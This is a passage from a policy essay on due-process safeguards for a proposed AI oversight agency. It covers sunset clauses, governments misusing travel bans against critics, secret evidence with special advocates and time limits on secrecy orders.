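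Even under a treaty with no end date, the powers over individuals could lapse every few years unless legislators renewed them. Britain's powers to restrict terrorism suspects expire after five years unless Parliament renews them. It did so in 2016 and 2021, so an expiry date forces a debate but may not end the powers.

### When officials use travel bans against critics

A regime that fails these tests can be used to suppress dissent. *How governments are weaponising travel bans to silence dissent* (Zawahir, Panait and Rizvi, 2026) gives examples from a report for the campaign group Index on Censorship. In Algeria, security agencies issue travel bans without a judge's oversight or a clear route of appeal. Mustapha Bendjama, a journalist under such a ban, called it "mental imprisonment" and said his sources had dried up. Indian officials stopped the photojournalist Sanna Irshad Mattoo from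 flying to New York to accept a Pulitzer Prize.

Saudi Arabia imprisoned Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds University, for tweets supporting women's rights. After her release, she faced an eight-year travel ban, which kept her from returning to Leeds. An auditor who checked only for a time limit would approve that ban. Zawahir and colleagues found that governments tend to impose travel bans around protests and elections, and that some extend them to relatives.

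The report comes from a group that campaigns for free expression, and most of its examples involve journalists and activists. It describes abuses but doesn't measure how often travel controls lead to them. Freedom House, another campaign group, counted at least 55 governments that had restricted critics' movement in the past decade.

The auditor of an AI regime should look for patterns across cases as well as checking each file. For example, the auditor could compare researchers who had publicly criticised the ban, or reported misconduct at the agency, with similar researchers who had stayed silent. If the first group lost their licences or had to wait for travel permission far more often, the agency could not defend its decisions just by showing that the paperwork was correct.

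### When the agency cannot explain itself

Some refusals are hard to explain safely. An informant inside a hidden project might name an engineer, and repeating the allegation could expose the informant. If officials withhold their reasons, as China's Order 841 allows, the person refused has almost nothing to respond to.

British courts have tied disclosure to the severity of the restriction. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that a terrorism suspect under a control order, which could confine people to their homes for much of the day, must know enough about the allegations to instruct the special advocate. A minister who would not disclose that much could not rely on the evidence. Two years later, in *Tariq v Home Office*, the Supreme Court did not require the same minimum for an immigration officer who had lost his clearance after police arrested relatives of his in a terrorism investigation.

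An AI agency could follow the same approach. It might use secret evidence to keep someone away from unreleased model weights, provided a special advocate could challenge that evidence. For an exit ban, the agency would have to disclose the core of the allegation or stop relying on the secret evidence. Before opening the secret file, the advocate should question the engineer at length about jobs, trips, payments and rented chips. The advocate would also need help from a court-appointed machine-learning expert, because few lawyers could tell a suspicious training run from an innocent one.

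Judges should also test the claim of secrecy. In November 2026 Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) considered whether the British government had to confirm that it had given Apple a technical capability notice, an order about helping the authorities access data. They held one part of the hearing in public, another without the campaign groups involved, and a third without Apple either. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for the excluded parties. The government said confirmation would harm national security, but the tribunal publicly confirmed the notice, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026).

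Explaining a refusal could also reveal prohibited research. Suppose a researcher proposes a cheaper training method, and the agency knows from a confidential report that something very similar works. Even an unexplained refusal would hint that the idea is promising. The agency could weaken the hint by refusing a wider class of proposals, though this would stop some harmless work. It should also tell the researcher that the objection is to the project, keep the refusal off their personal record and pay for the lost time. A panel of cleared scientists from outside the agency could check that the method was dangerous.

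Secrecy also needs a review date. In September 2023 the British government obtained an order hiding a leak of data about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Special advocates represented some of the applicants in closed cases, while the applicants could not be told about the leak. Serjeants' Inn (2026), a barristers' chambers, reports that officials had expected to need the order for four months, but it lasted 22. An AI agency should have to return to a judge every few months to justify continued secrecy, and give the person affected the full reasons once the danger has passed.
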